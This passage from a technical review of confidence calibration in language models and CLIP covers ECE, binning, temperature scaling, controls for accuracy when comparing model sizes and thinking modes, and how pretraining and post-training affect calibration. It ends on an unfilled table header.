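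Binning can correct almost any relationship between confidence and accuracy, as long as the test data resemble the held-out data, so nearly every model should end with a low ECE. A low ECE after binning therefore doesn't show that the models were miscalibrated in the same way. Temperature scaling is a better test of whether a difference is an offset, because it can only raise or lower confidence in general. By that test, T5-base's error was mostly an offset, but RoBERTa's error hasn't yet been fairly tested this way.

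Binning also needs enough labelled examples. Le Coz and colleagues applied it to two older language models, GPT-J and Llama-2 13B, which classified texts from instructions or a few examples in the prompt. They first used 300 labelled examples to apply another correction that raises accuracy, then fitted the binning on the same examples. Binning lowered ECE in 23 of 24 settings, but ECE was still between 2.1% and 9.6%. Some of the remaining ECE is noise, since each test set also had only 300 examples.

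### CLIP on three datasets

Each ECE cell in the table gives the value before correction, after ordinary temperature scaling and after binning.

| Dataset | Encoder | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-B/32 | 88.2% | 83.4% | 4.8%, 1.0%, 1.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-B/16 | 90.2% | 84.8% | 5.4%, 0.6%, 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-L/14 | 95.3% | 90.4% | 4.9%, 0.7%, 0.5% |
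| CIFAR-100 | ViT-B/32 | 62.3% | 52.8% | 9.5%, 2.2%, 1.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-B/16 | 66.7% | 56.0% | 10.6%, 2.7%, 1.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-L/14 | 76.0% | 65.0% | 11.0%, 2.7%, 1.5% |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/32 | 57.3% | 57.3% | 1.5%, 1.7%, 0.8% |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 62.9% | 62.6% | 1.8%, 1.9%, 0.7% |
| ImageNet | ViT-L/14 | 70.1% | 72.1% | 2.6%, 2.0%, 0.8% |

Encoder size made little difference to calibration. ViT-L/14 was 5 to 9 points more accurate than ViT-B/16, but their ECEs were within a point of each other before temperature scaling and almost equal after it. For most pretraining datasets, Tu and colleagues had found that the larger encoder had a lower ECE after scaling, but their averages included shifted versions of ImageNet.

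The dataset mattered far more. All three encoders were underconfident by 5 to 11 points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, while on ImageNet their average confidence was within 2 points of their accuracy. A temperature fitted on ImageNet would therefore do little to correct the two base encoders on CIFAR, and would make ViT-L/14 slightly worse there. Levine and colleagues had more success with a shared temperature, but their models came from other developers and were overconfident. For OpenAI's CLIP, the gap between confidence and accuracy depends on the combination of model and task.

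On ImageNet, CLIP had the lowest average ECE of six model families before correction (2.0%, against 4.4% to 16.5% for the others). It still had the lowest after ordinary temperature scaling (1.9% against 2.7% to 4.1%), but the highest after binning (0.8% against 0.4% to 0.6%). Le Coz and colleagues suggest that CLIP may behave differently because of its training on images and text, its zero-shot use or its very large training set. A simpler explanation is that chance inflates ECE more in less accurate models, and CLIP was less accurate than most of the others.

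### Differences in how well confidence ranks answers

The next table gives the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one, before correction and after binning.

| Dataset | T5-base | T5-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Fine Foods | 85.0%, 79.4% | 81.3%, 74.3% | 83.5%, 73.4% | 87.9%, 75.3% |
| DynaSent | 78.0%, 76.0% | 77.6%, 73.3% | 75.2%, 68.5% | 76.2%, 68.3% |
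| MNLI | 84.4%, 78.4% | 82.0%, 72.7% | 82.4%, 73.2% | 83.6%, 74.3% |
| Yahoo Answers | 81.6%, 80.0% | 81.1%, 79.1% | 78.6%, 67.9% | 79.1%, 73.0% |

Before recalibration, T5-large ranked its answers worse than T5-base on all four datasets, while RoBERTa-large ranked them better than RoBERTa-base on all four. Size also had opposite effects on ECE in the two families. General overconfidence cannot explain the ranking differences, because lowering all the confidences without changing their order leaves the ranking unchanged. However, several of the differences are a point or less, and each result comes from a single fine-tuned model.

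Recalibration closed the largest gap for T5, which was on Amazon reviews. Vector scaling, which adjusts each label's score separately, brought both sizes of T5 to 88% when fitted with the yes-or-no loss. T5-large had probably been too confident in some labels relative to others. On MNLI, the same method left T5-large three points behind.

Binning made the ranking worse for every text model, because it gives all the answers in a group the same confidence. RoBERTa lost the most, up to 13 points. Its confidences were packed close to 100%, so ten groups preserved few of the differences between them. CLIP's confidences were more spread out, and it lost less than one point on ImageNet.

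Someone who wants to send the most doubtful answers to a human may therefore be better off without binning. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to the held-out data, is a good alternative. With the yes-or-no question, it brought the text models' ECE to between 0.3% and 1.7% and left the ranking of their answers almost unchanged. Le Coz and colleagues recommend binning in general, but temperature scaling or isotonic regression when the order of the answers matters.

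### Errors that a low ECE can hide

A single correction for all labels can hide errors that depend on the label. Suppose a model that classifies reviews gives 80% confidence to each of 100 "positive" answers and 100 "negative" ones. If 95 of the positive answers and 65 of the negative ones are right, the overall accuracy is 80% and the ECE is zero, although the confidence is wrong for both labels. Gupta and Ramdas show that a classifier can be calibrated overall and still be badly miscalibrated for every label it predicts. Binning the confidences of all labels together cannot correct this per-label miscalibration. It is also hard to detect on ImageNet, where Le Coz and colleagues had only about 25 test images per class.

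The approach also ignores the labels the model did not choose. Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026) note that reducing calibration to the top answer assumes the user cares only about that answer. A doctor may also need to know whether the second most likely diagnosis has a probability of 2% or 20%.

The most serious limit for comparing models is that all these tests used data from the same source as the fitting data. A binned confidence of 0.78 means that 78% of similar answers in the held-out set were right. If accuracy in that group falls to 60% on data from another source, the confidence will still be 0.78. Temperatures have the same weakness. Desai and Durrett found that a temperature fitted on SWAG hardly helped on HellaSWAG. Two models with equal ECE after binning may therefore differ again on shifted data, where Xiao and colleagues found that large versions had the advantage.

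## Whether the effect of size is an effect of accuracy

Larger models are usually more accurate than smaller ones, and accuracy affects both ECE and the Brier score. A larger model can therefore score better on both without expressing its confidence any differently. For example, if two models give every answer 90% confidence, and one is right 60% of the time and the other 80%, the less accurate model has an ECE of 0.30 and a Brier score of 0.33, while the more accurate one has an ECE of 0.10 and a Brier score of 0.17.

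| Confidence in every answer | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60% | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 60% | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If both models always give a confidence of 0.9, the more accurate one has a third of the other's ECE and half its Brier score. If the confidence is always 0.6, the more accurate model has the higher ECE because it is underconfident. Most language models are overconfident on hard questions, so in published comparisons the larger model's higher accuracy usually improves its scores.

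The effect doesn't require constant confidence. Suppose two models are overconfident at every level, and both have an average confidence of 0.95 when right and 0.85 when wrong. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* proves that ECE is then

ECE = 0.85 − accuracy × (1 − 0.95 + 0.85).

At 60% accuracy this gives 0.31, and at 80% it gives 0.13.

A model that assigns 0.9 confidence to its answers and is right 80% of the time is better calibrated, and better for its users, than one that assigns the same confidence and is right 60% of the time. But the comparison doesn't show that the more accurate model is better at recognizing when it may be wrong. Researchers sometimes infer this stronger claim from a lower ECE, as Xiao and colleagues did when they suggested that larger models are more aware of their uncertainty in commonsense reasoning.

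Some earlier results are consistent with larger models being better calibrated because they are more accurate. In Dan and Roth's tests on shifted data, BERT-base had a much lower ECE than the 2-layer model where it was much more accurate, but only a slightly lower ECE where their accuracy was similar. Other results do not fit this explanation, since T5-large was more accurate than T5-base but had a higher ECE, and ECE fell with size in the Pythia models although their accuracy barely changed.

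### Three controls for accuracy

*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* tries to remove the effect of accuracy from comparisons between language models. It compares three pairs of sizes: Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion. It also compares two modes of each of five models: three Qwen3 models with "thinking" (long reasoning before the answer) on or off, and two GPT-OSS models at high or low reasoning effort.

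FreshQA and TriviaQA test factual knowledge, while GPQA Diamond, LiveBench and MMLU-Pro test reasoning, including graduate-level science. The researchers measured confidence as a stated number, as P(True) and as agreement among ten sampled answers.

Across the eight pairs and five datasets, a larger advantage in accuracy tended to come with a larger advantage in ECE. The correlation between the two gaps was −0.67 (95% confidence interval −0.81 to −0.45). This correlation pools the size and thinking comparisons, so it does not measure the effect of size alone.

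The paper then repeats each comparison with three controls:

- The same-outcome control keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. The two models then have identical accuracy. In a typical comparison this kept 78% of the questions, and it never kept fewer than 55%.
- The reweighting control keeps every question but changes how much each one counts. To bring a model from 80% accuracy down to 60%, it multiplies the weight of each right answer by 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, and the weight of each wrong answer by 0.4/0.2, or 2. It then recalculates ECE with these weights and compares it with the weaker model's.
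- The shared-answer control collects the answers that both models gave to a question and has each model rate all of them. Both models then rate the same mixture of right and wrong answers.

### How often the rankings changed

A control reversed the ranking in 0% to 53% of size comparisons, depending on the control, the measure and the source of the confidence. The average was 35% on the knowledge datasets and 37% on the reasoning datasets. Some reversals may be due to chance, since GPQA Diamond and LiveBench have only about 200 questions each, so the researchers resampled the questions 2,000 times. Of 720 comparisons of size or thinking mode, 265 showed a reversal, and 122 (about one in six of all comparisons) stayed reversed in at least 95% of the resamples.

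The paper's appendix gives results for each model. The next table shows in how many of ten comparisons (two families on five datasets) the larger Qwen2.5 or Llama 3.1 model had the lower ECE.

| Source of confidence | No control | Same outcome | Reweighting | Shared answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 10 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| P(True) | 7 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Agreement among answers | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

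When the models stated their confidence as a number, the larger model always had the lower ECE without a control. That advantage disappeared in about half the comparisons under the first two controls but remained in all ten when both models rated the same answers. When confidence was measured by agreement among answers, the larger model had no consistent advantage even without a control.

The table leaves out GPT-OSS because the appendix does not contain a controlled comparison of its two sizes. The rows for that comparison repeat the figures from comparing each model with its own low-effort mode. On MMLU-Pro, for example, the reweighting matched the smaller model to an accuracy of 74.8% and the larger one to 85.2%. In four other places the appendix gives identical figures for both sizes of Qwen2.5, probably through copying errors, and the table does not count these as wins for the larger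 model.

Two examples from MMLU-Pro show how much the results of the controls can differ. Both use stated confidence, and each cell gives the smaller model's value, then the larger model's.

| Family | Accuracy | ECE, no control | ECE, same outcome | ECE, reweighting | ECE, shared answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 49.0%, 71.6% | 44.8%, 23.0% | 28.3%, 28.0% | 44.8%, 43.6% | 34.2%, 31.1% |
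| Llama 3.1 | 31.6%, 57.6% | 57.3%, 28.5% | 49.4%, 34.1% | 57.7%, 40.2% | 47.5%, 28.5% |

For Qwen2.5, the difference in ECE between the larger and smaller models was almost the same as the difference in accuracy. If both models were overconfident throughout, their average confidences were 94% and 95%, so they were about equally confident and the larger one was right more often. The two models also had nearly the same same-outcome ECE and nearly the same reweighted ECE. For Llama 3.1, the larger model's ECE was at least 15 points lower under every control, so accuracy cannot explain all of the difference.

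The results for tasks with partial credit resemble those for Qwen2.5 more than those for Llama 3.1. The researchers asked both sizes of Qwen2.5 to predict what fraction of a set of instructions their response would satisfy, or what fraction of tests their code would pass. Without a control, the larger model had the lower ECE on both tasks, but it had the higher ECE under both the same-outcome and reweighting controls.

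### Testing the controls on calibrated models

The reweighting control can penalize a model for being both accurate and calibrated. Suppose a model gives every answer 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time, so its ECE is zero. Reweighting it to 60% accuracy leaves its confidence at 80% and raises its ECE to 0.20. A weaker model that gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 60% of the time has an ECE of 0.10, so the control reverses the ranking of the two models.

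The result also depends on which model the researchers reweight. For example, one calibrated model might have 80% confidence and accuracy, and another 60%. If the stronger model is reweighted down to 60% accuracy, its ECE becomes 0.20 and the weaker model's stays at zero. If the weaker model is instead reweighted up to 80%, its ECE becomes 0.20 and the stronger model's stays at zero.

More varied confidence reduces the penalty but seldom removes it. Suppose a calibrated model gives half its answers 100% confidence and the other half 60%, so its accuracy is 80%. Reweighting the answers so that 60% are right gives an ECE of 0.15. The penalty would disappear only if the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

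The control assumes that if a model's accuracy were lower, its confidence in its right answers and its confidence in its wrong answers would each stay the same. The paper calls this assumption conditional exchangeability. A model that could detect harder questions would become less confident in both kinds of answer. The assumption is reasonable for a model that reports 95% confidence on every question, but it rules out lowering confidence on harder questions, which a good confidence measure should do.

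The same-outcome control has a related problem. When two models are both perfectly calibrated, it can make either one look better calibrated than the other, depending on how hard the test is. Suppose the weaker model has 60% confidence and accuracy, the stronger one has 80%, and the stronger one is right wherever the weaker one is. The control drops the 20% of questions that only the stronger model got right. Both models are right on 75% of the rest, so the weaker model has an ECE of 0.15 and the stronger one 0.05. On a harder test, where the models have 20% and 40% confidence and accuracy, both are right on 25% of the remaining questions, so the weaker model has an ECE of 0.05 and the stronger one 0.15.

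The paper recommends the reweighting control as the default and the same-outcome control as a check on it, and notes that in 79% of cases the two agreed on whether a ranking reversed. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because both controls evaluate models at an accuracy they did not have. The controls are most useful for testing whether a difference in ECE could have come from accuracy alone, and they cannot show which model is better calibrated.

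The shared-answer control avoids this penalty, since a model that gives every answer the right probability has an ECE of zero. But it tests how well a model judges a set of answers, some written by another model, while a user usually needs to know how far to trust the model's own answer. It also doesn't hold knowledge constant. A larger model that knows more facts should be better at spotting wrong answers, so its advantage may still come from that knowledge rather than from a separate skill at judging its own reliability.

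### Thinking modes

Thinking usually improves accuracy too, so the same problem affects comparisons between thinking and non-thinking modes. On LiveBench, thinking raised the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 from 38.5% to 77.0% and lowered the ECE of its stated confidence from 55.4% to 16.0%. Under the same-outcome control, the ECE was about 31% in both modes, and after reweighting it was 55.1% without thinking and 53.4% with it. Nearly all the improvement in ECE could therefore have come from getting more answers right.

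Rankings of thinking modes reversed in up to 65% of cases. The average was 33% on the knowledge datasets and 45% on the reasoning datasets, where thinking tends to change accuracy most.

Thinking sometimes made calibration worse even before any control was applied. On FreshQA, it raised the accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 from 31.3% to 41.6%, but the ECE of the model's stated confidence rose from 37.6% to 52.8%. In other cases, thinking improved calibration even after controls were applied. On TriviaQA, it lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's ECE from 11.9% to 7.4% when confidence was measured by agreement among answers, and calibration was still better with thinking under both the same-outcome and reweighting controls.

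### Stated confidence in small models

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* tested 11 instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and on TruthfulQA. Every model's median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 on both tests, so ECE fell with size mainly because accuracy rose towards that level.

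The table gives the results for Qwen2.5 on ARC-Challenge. The last column is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

| Parameters | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after Platt scaling | Right answer ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.7% | 49.7% | 2.2% | 52% |
| 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 21.0% | 9.1% | 49% |
| 3 billion | 75.0% | 22.9% | 1.5% | 55% |
| 7 billion | 87.9% | 4.3% | 2.6% | 58% |
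| 14 billion | 91.8% | 2.3% | 3.3% | 66% |

Confidence varied somewhat with size. Between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, accuracy rose by 8.5 points, but ECE also rose. If both models were overconfident at every confidence level, average confidence increased from about 88% to 98%.

Platt scaling resembles temperature scaling but can also shift all the confidences up or down. The shift matters for small models when they state more than 50% confidence in every answer but are right less than half the time, because Platt scaling can bring those stated confidences below 50% and temperature scaling can't. After Platt scaling was fitted on 200 labelled questions, the smallest model was about as well calibrated as the largest, so almost all of the original 47-point difference in ECE came from a difference in average overconfidence.

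Even after correction, the smallest model's confidences are of little use, because they hardly distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Size seemed to help with this. The chance that a right answer got a higher confidence than a wrong one rose from about 50% to 66%, and higher accuracy does not automatically raise this measure. But Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, which answered 89.2% of the ARC questions correctly, scored only 51% on it, close to chance.

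### Questions on which three models agree

Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, found that larger models had worse Brier scores at equal accuracy. They compared Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (12 billion) and Phi-4 (14 billion) on science and mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro that all three models got right (780) or all three got wrong (656), so each model's accuracy was 54.3%.

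The confidence came from probes, small classifiers that predict from a model's internal state whether its answer is right. Hager and colleagues had trained the probes on easy questions, where the models made few mistakes.

When the probes used the models' states after answering, the Brier score on the full set of questions improved with size, from 0.42 for Llama to 0.39 for Gemma and 0.27 for Phi-4. The filtering reversed this order, but it also raised Llama's accuracy from 36.6% to 54.3% and lowered Phi-4's from 68.0% to 54.3%. If the probes were overconfident, these changes in accuracy alone would improve Llama's score and worsen Phi-4's. The same-outcome control has the same weakness.

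Three models are also too few to establish a trend, especially when they come from three different developers and differ in size by less than a factor of two. Hager and colleagues acknowledge that their filter probably keeps the easiest and hardest questions. The trend also depended on the probes. When the researchers trained new probes on versions of the models deliberately made less certain, the Brier score no longer changed consistently with size.

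### Hard and easy tests

The difficulty of a test affects calibration in much the same way as a model's accuracy does. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models to state their confidence on six sets of questions. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy 79%, but the models were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists have known this pattern in people since the 1970s as the hard-easy effect.

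Michael and colleagues created a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the type of question. It gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached, and the model guesses when they will die. The model also states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers compare this stated confidence with the probability calculated from official US life tables. For a margin of one year, average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. For 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%.

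Michael and colleagues attribute the effect to confidence varying less with difficulty than accuracy does. This complicates comparisons between models of different sizes. Suppose two models each have an average confidence of 40% plus half their accuracy.

| Test | Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Smaller | 30% | 55% | 25 points |
| Hard | Larger | 50% | 65% | 15 points |
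| Easy | Smaller | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Easy | Larger | 96% | 88% | 8 points |

The larger model looks better calibrated on the hard test and worse on the easy one, although the rule linking confidence to accuracy is the same for both. A researcher who used only one test could therefore conclude that size either improves or harms calibration, depending on the test.

Rankings of real models change in this way too. On a set of logic problems from a law school entrance exam, OpenAI's o3 had an ECE of 15% and GPT-4o had 50%. On reading questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam, o3 had the higher ECE, at 22% compared with 15% for GPT-4o. o3 was right on 97.7% of the SAT questions, but its average confidence was 75.6%.

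Each cell gives the values for two sizes of Llama 3.1, first the version with 8 billion parameters and then the one with 70 billion.

| Test | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic problems (LSAT-AR) | 33.7%, 38.4% | 88.8%, 89.5% | 57%, 52% |
| Life expectancy (LifeEval) | 48.4%, 53.5% | 59.9%, 72.0% | 14%, 19% |
| Judging given answers (HaluEval) | 52.1%, 52.1% | 71.2%, 63.7% | 20%, 14% |
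| True-or-false trivia (BoolQ) | 69.3%, 78.6% | 86.0%, 90.6% | 17%, 12% |
| Reading (SAT-EN) | 83.8%, 91.9% | 85.5%, 85.8% | 12%, 10% |
| Science (SciQ) | 91.1%, 95.4% | 94.5%, 94.7% | 5%, 4% |

On logic, reading and science, the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter models stated almost the same confidence, but the larger one was more accurate. Michael and colleagues found that only the 8-billion-parameter model was overconfident on the easy reading and science tests. They attribute this to its small size, but its lower accuracy seems to explain the overconfidence.

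HaluEval removes this problem by giving every model the same answers to rate, about half of them false. The larger model had lower average confidence and lower ECE, although accuracy did not differ. This agrees with the shared-answer control in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, where the larger Llama 3.1 was also better calibrated when it stated its confidence as a number. On LifeEval, however, the larger model's confidence rose by 12 points, while the quality of its guesses rose by only 5.

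LifeEval also measures how much overconfidence grows as questions get harder. A value of 0 means that confidence falls as much as accuracy does, and a value of 1 means that confidence does not change. The smaller Llama scored 0.94 and the larger one, nine times its size, scored 0.87, which is only a slight improvement. Five reasoning models averaged 0.17, although some may have recalled the answers. An automated check found that three of them clearly used actual life-table values in at least half of their responses.

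### Accuracy and size across ten confidence measures

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on four sets of factual questions, using ten methods of estimating confidence. The models whose sizes are known have 7 to 123 billion parameters. Difficulty again had a large effect. The models were nearly 50 percentage points less accurate on PopQA than on SciQ, and their stated confidence had an average ECE of 61% on PopQA and 15% on SciQ.

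Within each dataset, however, accuracy was almost unrelated to calibration. Its average rank correlation was −0.07 with ECE and −0.17 with the Brier score. These figures are not directly comparable with the correlation of −0.67 in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*. Xia and colleagues pooled all ten methods, including several that can adjust to a model's accuracy because they learn from labelled examples how often it is right. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* compares gaps between pairs of models, using methods that don't make this adjustment. Accuracy is therefore likely to distort a comparison most when confidence stays high regardless of what the model gets right.

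Xia and colleagues also tested whether confidence stays the same when a prompt or an answer is rephrased, and whether it changes when the answer means something different. Larger models did slightly better on these tests, but the trend often varied with the model family and the method. ECE, the Brier score and the ranking of answers also improved with size, though less than in earlier studies, which usually tested only one or two methods.

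The tests of wording can expose a weakness that ECE misses. In a simulation, Xia and colleagues set confidence to the probability of getting each question right, regardless of the answer given. The ECE was only 1%, and right answers ranked above wrong ones 83% of the time, but contradictory answers to the same question always received the same confidence. Real models came close to this when they stated their confidence as a number. On average, their confidence differed by only 3 to 8 percentage points more between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning.

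## How pretraining and post-training shape calibration

Minimizing the pretraining loss should give a language model calibrated next-word probabilities, but users usually want to know whether a whole answer is right.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of France, and a model answers "Paris" with a probability of 40%, "It's Paris" with 30% and "The capital of France is Paris" with 20%. The model is 90% likely to answer Paris, but none of its next-word probabilities is 90%, because the first word also depends on phrasing. A model that matched the distribution of human text exactly would be calibrated on whole answers too. Real models match it only approximately, and small errors in many next-word probabilities can add up to a large error in the probability of an answer.

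### How whole answers can become calibrated

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple propose an explanation of when whole answers are calibrated. They sample 50 answers, group them by meaning, and measure confidence by how much the answers agree. The largest group counts as the model's answer. For mathematics problems, they usually extract the final answer with a simple text search. For other questions, they use another language model, Qwen3-14B, to reduce each response to a short standard answer.

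Nakkiran and colleagues base their explanation on the training loss. Suppose a model has 70% confidence in its answers to a set of questions but gets only 60% of them right. Lowering its confidence to 60% would cut the part of its loss that depends on the choice of answer from 0.696 to 0.673. Pretraining should produce such an improvement if it is easy to learn. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment, based only on its confidence in its top answer, would lower its loss.

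Adjusting confidence in an answer is difficult for a language model because it produces one word at a time. Suppose it starts half its answers with "It's" and half with "The". After "It's" it says Paris 80% of the time, and after "The" 60% of the time, so its overall confidence in Paris is 70%. To lower this to 60% in the way the theory describes, the model must reduce the probability of "It's" from 50% to about 48%, before it has named any city. It can do this only if it can already predict, from the question and the words so far, how likely it is to say Paris.

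The theory's main prediction is therefore that a base language model should be calibrated on questions where it can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing, even if it doesn't know which answer is correct.

Parts of the argument remain unproved. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining makes every easily learned improvement, but earlier proofs support only a weaker version of this. They also show that a small addition to the model could represent the necessary adjustments, but this does not guarantee that training finds them. The argument also requires low loss on the type of question being tested, as well as on the pretraining text overall. A model might therefore be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, where the correct answers contradict misconceptions common in human text.

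### Tests of the theory

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They tested the models on two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions, all open-ended, with five solved examples in each prompt. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after step-by-step reasoning. The researchers measured calibration error with a version of ECE that smooths over nearby confidences instead of dividing them into groups.

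Base language models were well calibrated whether they answered in a phrase or a full sentence. On mathematics problems, however, they became underconfident when they reasoned before answering. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but many of the sampled answers disagreed with it. For example, if 30 of 50 attempts reach the right answer and the other 20 make scattered mistakes, the model's confidence in that answer is only 60%.

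The theory predicts that reasoning can disrupt calibration in this way, because on a hard problem a model usually can't predict its final answer until it has worked through the steps.

The researchers tested this more directly on GSM8K, using base versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained a small LoRA correction to predict the distribution of each model's answers from the question alone. The model was better calibrated where these predictions were more accurate. This is good evidence for the theory because the test doesn't use the correct answers, although it covers only one model family and one dataset.

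#### Capability and multiple-choice questions

Nakkiran and colleagues found that calibration error was unrelated to accuracy among base language models that answered directly. They used accuracy as a stand-in for scale because many developers do not disclose how much data and computing power they used to train their models.

This seems to conflict with Kadavath and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues, who found that ECE on multiple-choice questions fell as base language models grew. But the two formats require different things of a model. On an open question, a model that doesn't know the answer often gives many different ones, so its confidence falls along with its accuracy. On a multiple-choice question, it must also match each letter to the right option and divide its probability among the letters accordingly.

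A small model may not have learned the lettered format well. If it gave "A" a probability of 45% on every question and was right 25% of the time, its ECE would be 20%, yet it could still be well calibrated on open questions. A larger model that used the letters properly would then have a lower ECE on multiple-choice questions without being better calibrated on open ones. This would fit the theory, since more adjustments may be easy for a larger model to learn, but the experiments did not test this explanation.

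Nakkiran and colleagues also explain why base language models are more consistently calibrated than image classifiers. Developers of language models watch the loss on new text and stop pretraining before it rises. Developers of image classifiers often keep training past that point to gain accuracy, as Guo and colleagues did.

### Why long text is different

Errors accumulate in long text because each word a model generates becomes part of the input for the next. Cao and colleagues define the resulting miscalibration as follows:

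entropy calibration error = average of −log p(generated text) − average of −log p(human text)

Here p is the probability the model gives to a text. The first average is the model's entropy, or uncertainty about what it will write, and the second is its loss. If they are equal, the model is entropy calibrated. If the entropy is higher than the loss, the model is underconfident, and its text tends to become incoherent. If the entropy is lower, the model is overconfident, and its text tends to become repetitive.

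Cao and colleagues gave models the first 128 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, a story or a solution to a programming problem, and had them continue it for up to 1,024 tokens. They estimated how the error changes with scale. The table gives the exponents, and a more negative exponent means the error falls faster as scale increases.

| Text | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | Predicted by theory |
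|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | about 0 | about −0.13 | 0.09 |
| Stories | about 0 | about −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Code | about −0.2 | about −0.35 | −0.33 |

An exponent of −0.10 means that multiplying the scale by k multiplies the error by k^(−0.10). Cutting the error to a tenth therefore requires increasing the scale by a factor of 10^(1/0.10), or ten billion. The same reduction would need a factor of about 50 million with an exponent of −0.13, and about 700 with an exponent of −0.35.

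The predictions come from a simplified model by Cao and colleagues, in which generation derails whenever it produces a word that appeared only once in training. A few words are very common and a great many are rare, so more training text repeats some of the words seen only once but also introduces new rare ones. If a word's frequency is proportional to 1/rank^α, the chance of producing a word seen only once scales as m^(1/α − 1), where m is the amount of training data. The exponent is −0.10 for stories, where α is about 1.11, and −0.33 for code, where α is 1.5.

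Three datasets are too few to confirm the theory. The newer families improved faster with size than the older ones. Cao and colleagues suspect that the newer families' developers finished pretraining on cleaner and less varied text, but only Pythia's training details are public.

Developers keep long text coherent by lowering the temperature or excluding unlikely words. Lowering the temperature reduced entropy but raised the loss on human text, which means the models covered less of the variety in human writing. Instruction tuning had the same two effects, and it left the largest models with too little entropy. Cao and colleagues prove that a model could in theory become calibrated without raising this loss, by adjusting the probability of each candidate word according to how uncertain the text after it would be, but their procedure is too slow to use.

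### Calibration before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison of a model's calibration before and after post-training. On a subset of MMLU, the pretrained GPT-4 had an ECE of 0.7%, while the post-trained version had 7.4%. Kadavath and colleagues had already found that preference training made one of Anthropic's models overconfident.

Later studies have repeated the finding in many models, including the six that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* that post-trained models from four families were consistently overconfident on MMLU.

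#### Which stage does the damage

Post-training usually starts with instruction tuning, in which the model imitates example responses, and continues with preference training. One common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model on pairs of better and worse responses. Many developers add reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

Luo and colleagues tested versions of Llama 3.1 8B that the Allen Institute for AI had released after each stage of post-training. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, ECE was 14.9% after instruction tuning, 25.1% after DPO and 25.2% after reinforcement learning. They do not give a figure for the pretrained Llama 3.1 on this test, but its predecessor, the pretrained Llama 3 8B, had an ECE of 9.5%.

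DPO therefore raised ECE by about 10 percentage points, while reinforcement learning barely raised it. The model was already very overconfident when reinforcement learning began, so this doesn't show that reinforcement learning is harmless. Nakkiran and colleagues also found that DPO harmed calibration the most when they compared three versions of Mistral 7B on open questions. The pretrained and instruction-tuned versions were better calibrated than the version also trained with DPO.

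Instruction tuning can also cause overconfidence. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used tests covering 29 and 42 languages. Tuning on data from widely used languages made models much more confident even in languages with little training data, but hardly more accurate. Label smoothing reduced this overconfidence without instruction data in those languages.

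The pretraining data also affect calibration across languages. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Qwen2.5, whose pretraining covered 29 languages, had an ECE of 15.8% in English and 21.2% in other languages. The gap was much smaller for Qwen3, which covered 119 languages and had an ECE of 12.1% in English and 13.7% in other languages, but the two models also differ in other ways.

The same study also measured confidence at the models' intermediate layers. In most languages other than English, a layer shortly before the last gave better-calibrated confidence than the last layer. The researchers suggest that post-training focused on English distorts the final layers, but pretraining on mostly English text could have the same effect.

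#### Differences between post-trained models

The effect of post-training varies widely. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four post-trained models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and two science tests. They fitted temperatures either on similar questions or on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and responses. They also measured calibration on open trivia questions, grouping answers by meaning.

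| Model | ECE, no correction | Temperature from similar questions | Temperature from Alpaca | Error on open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
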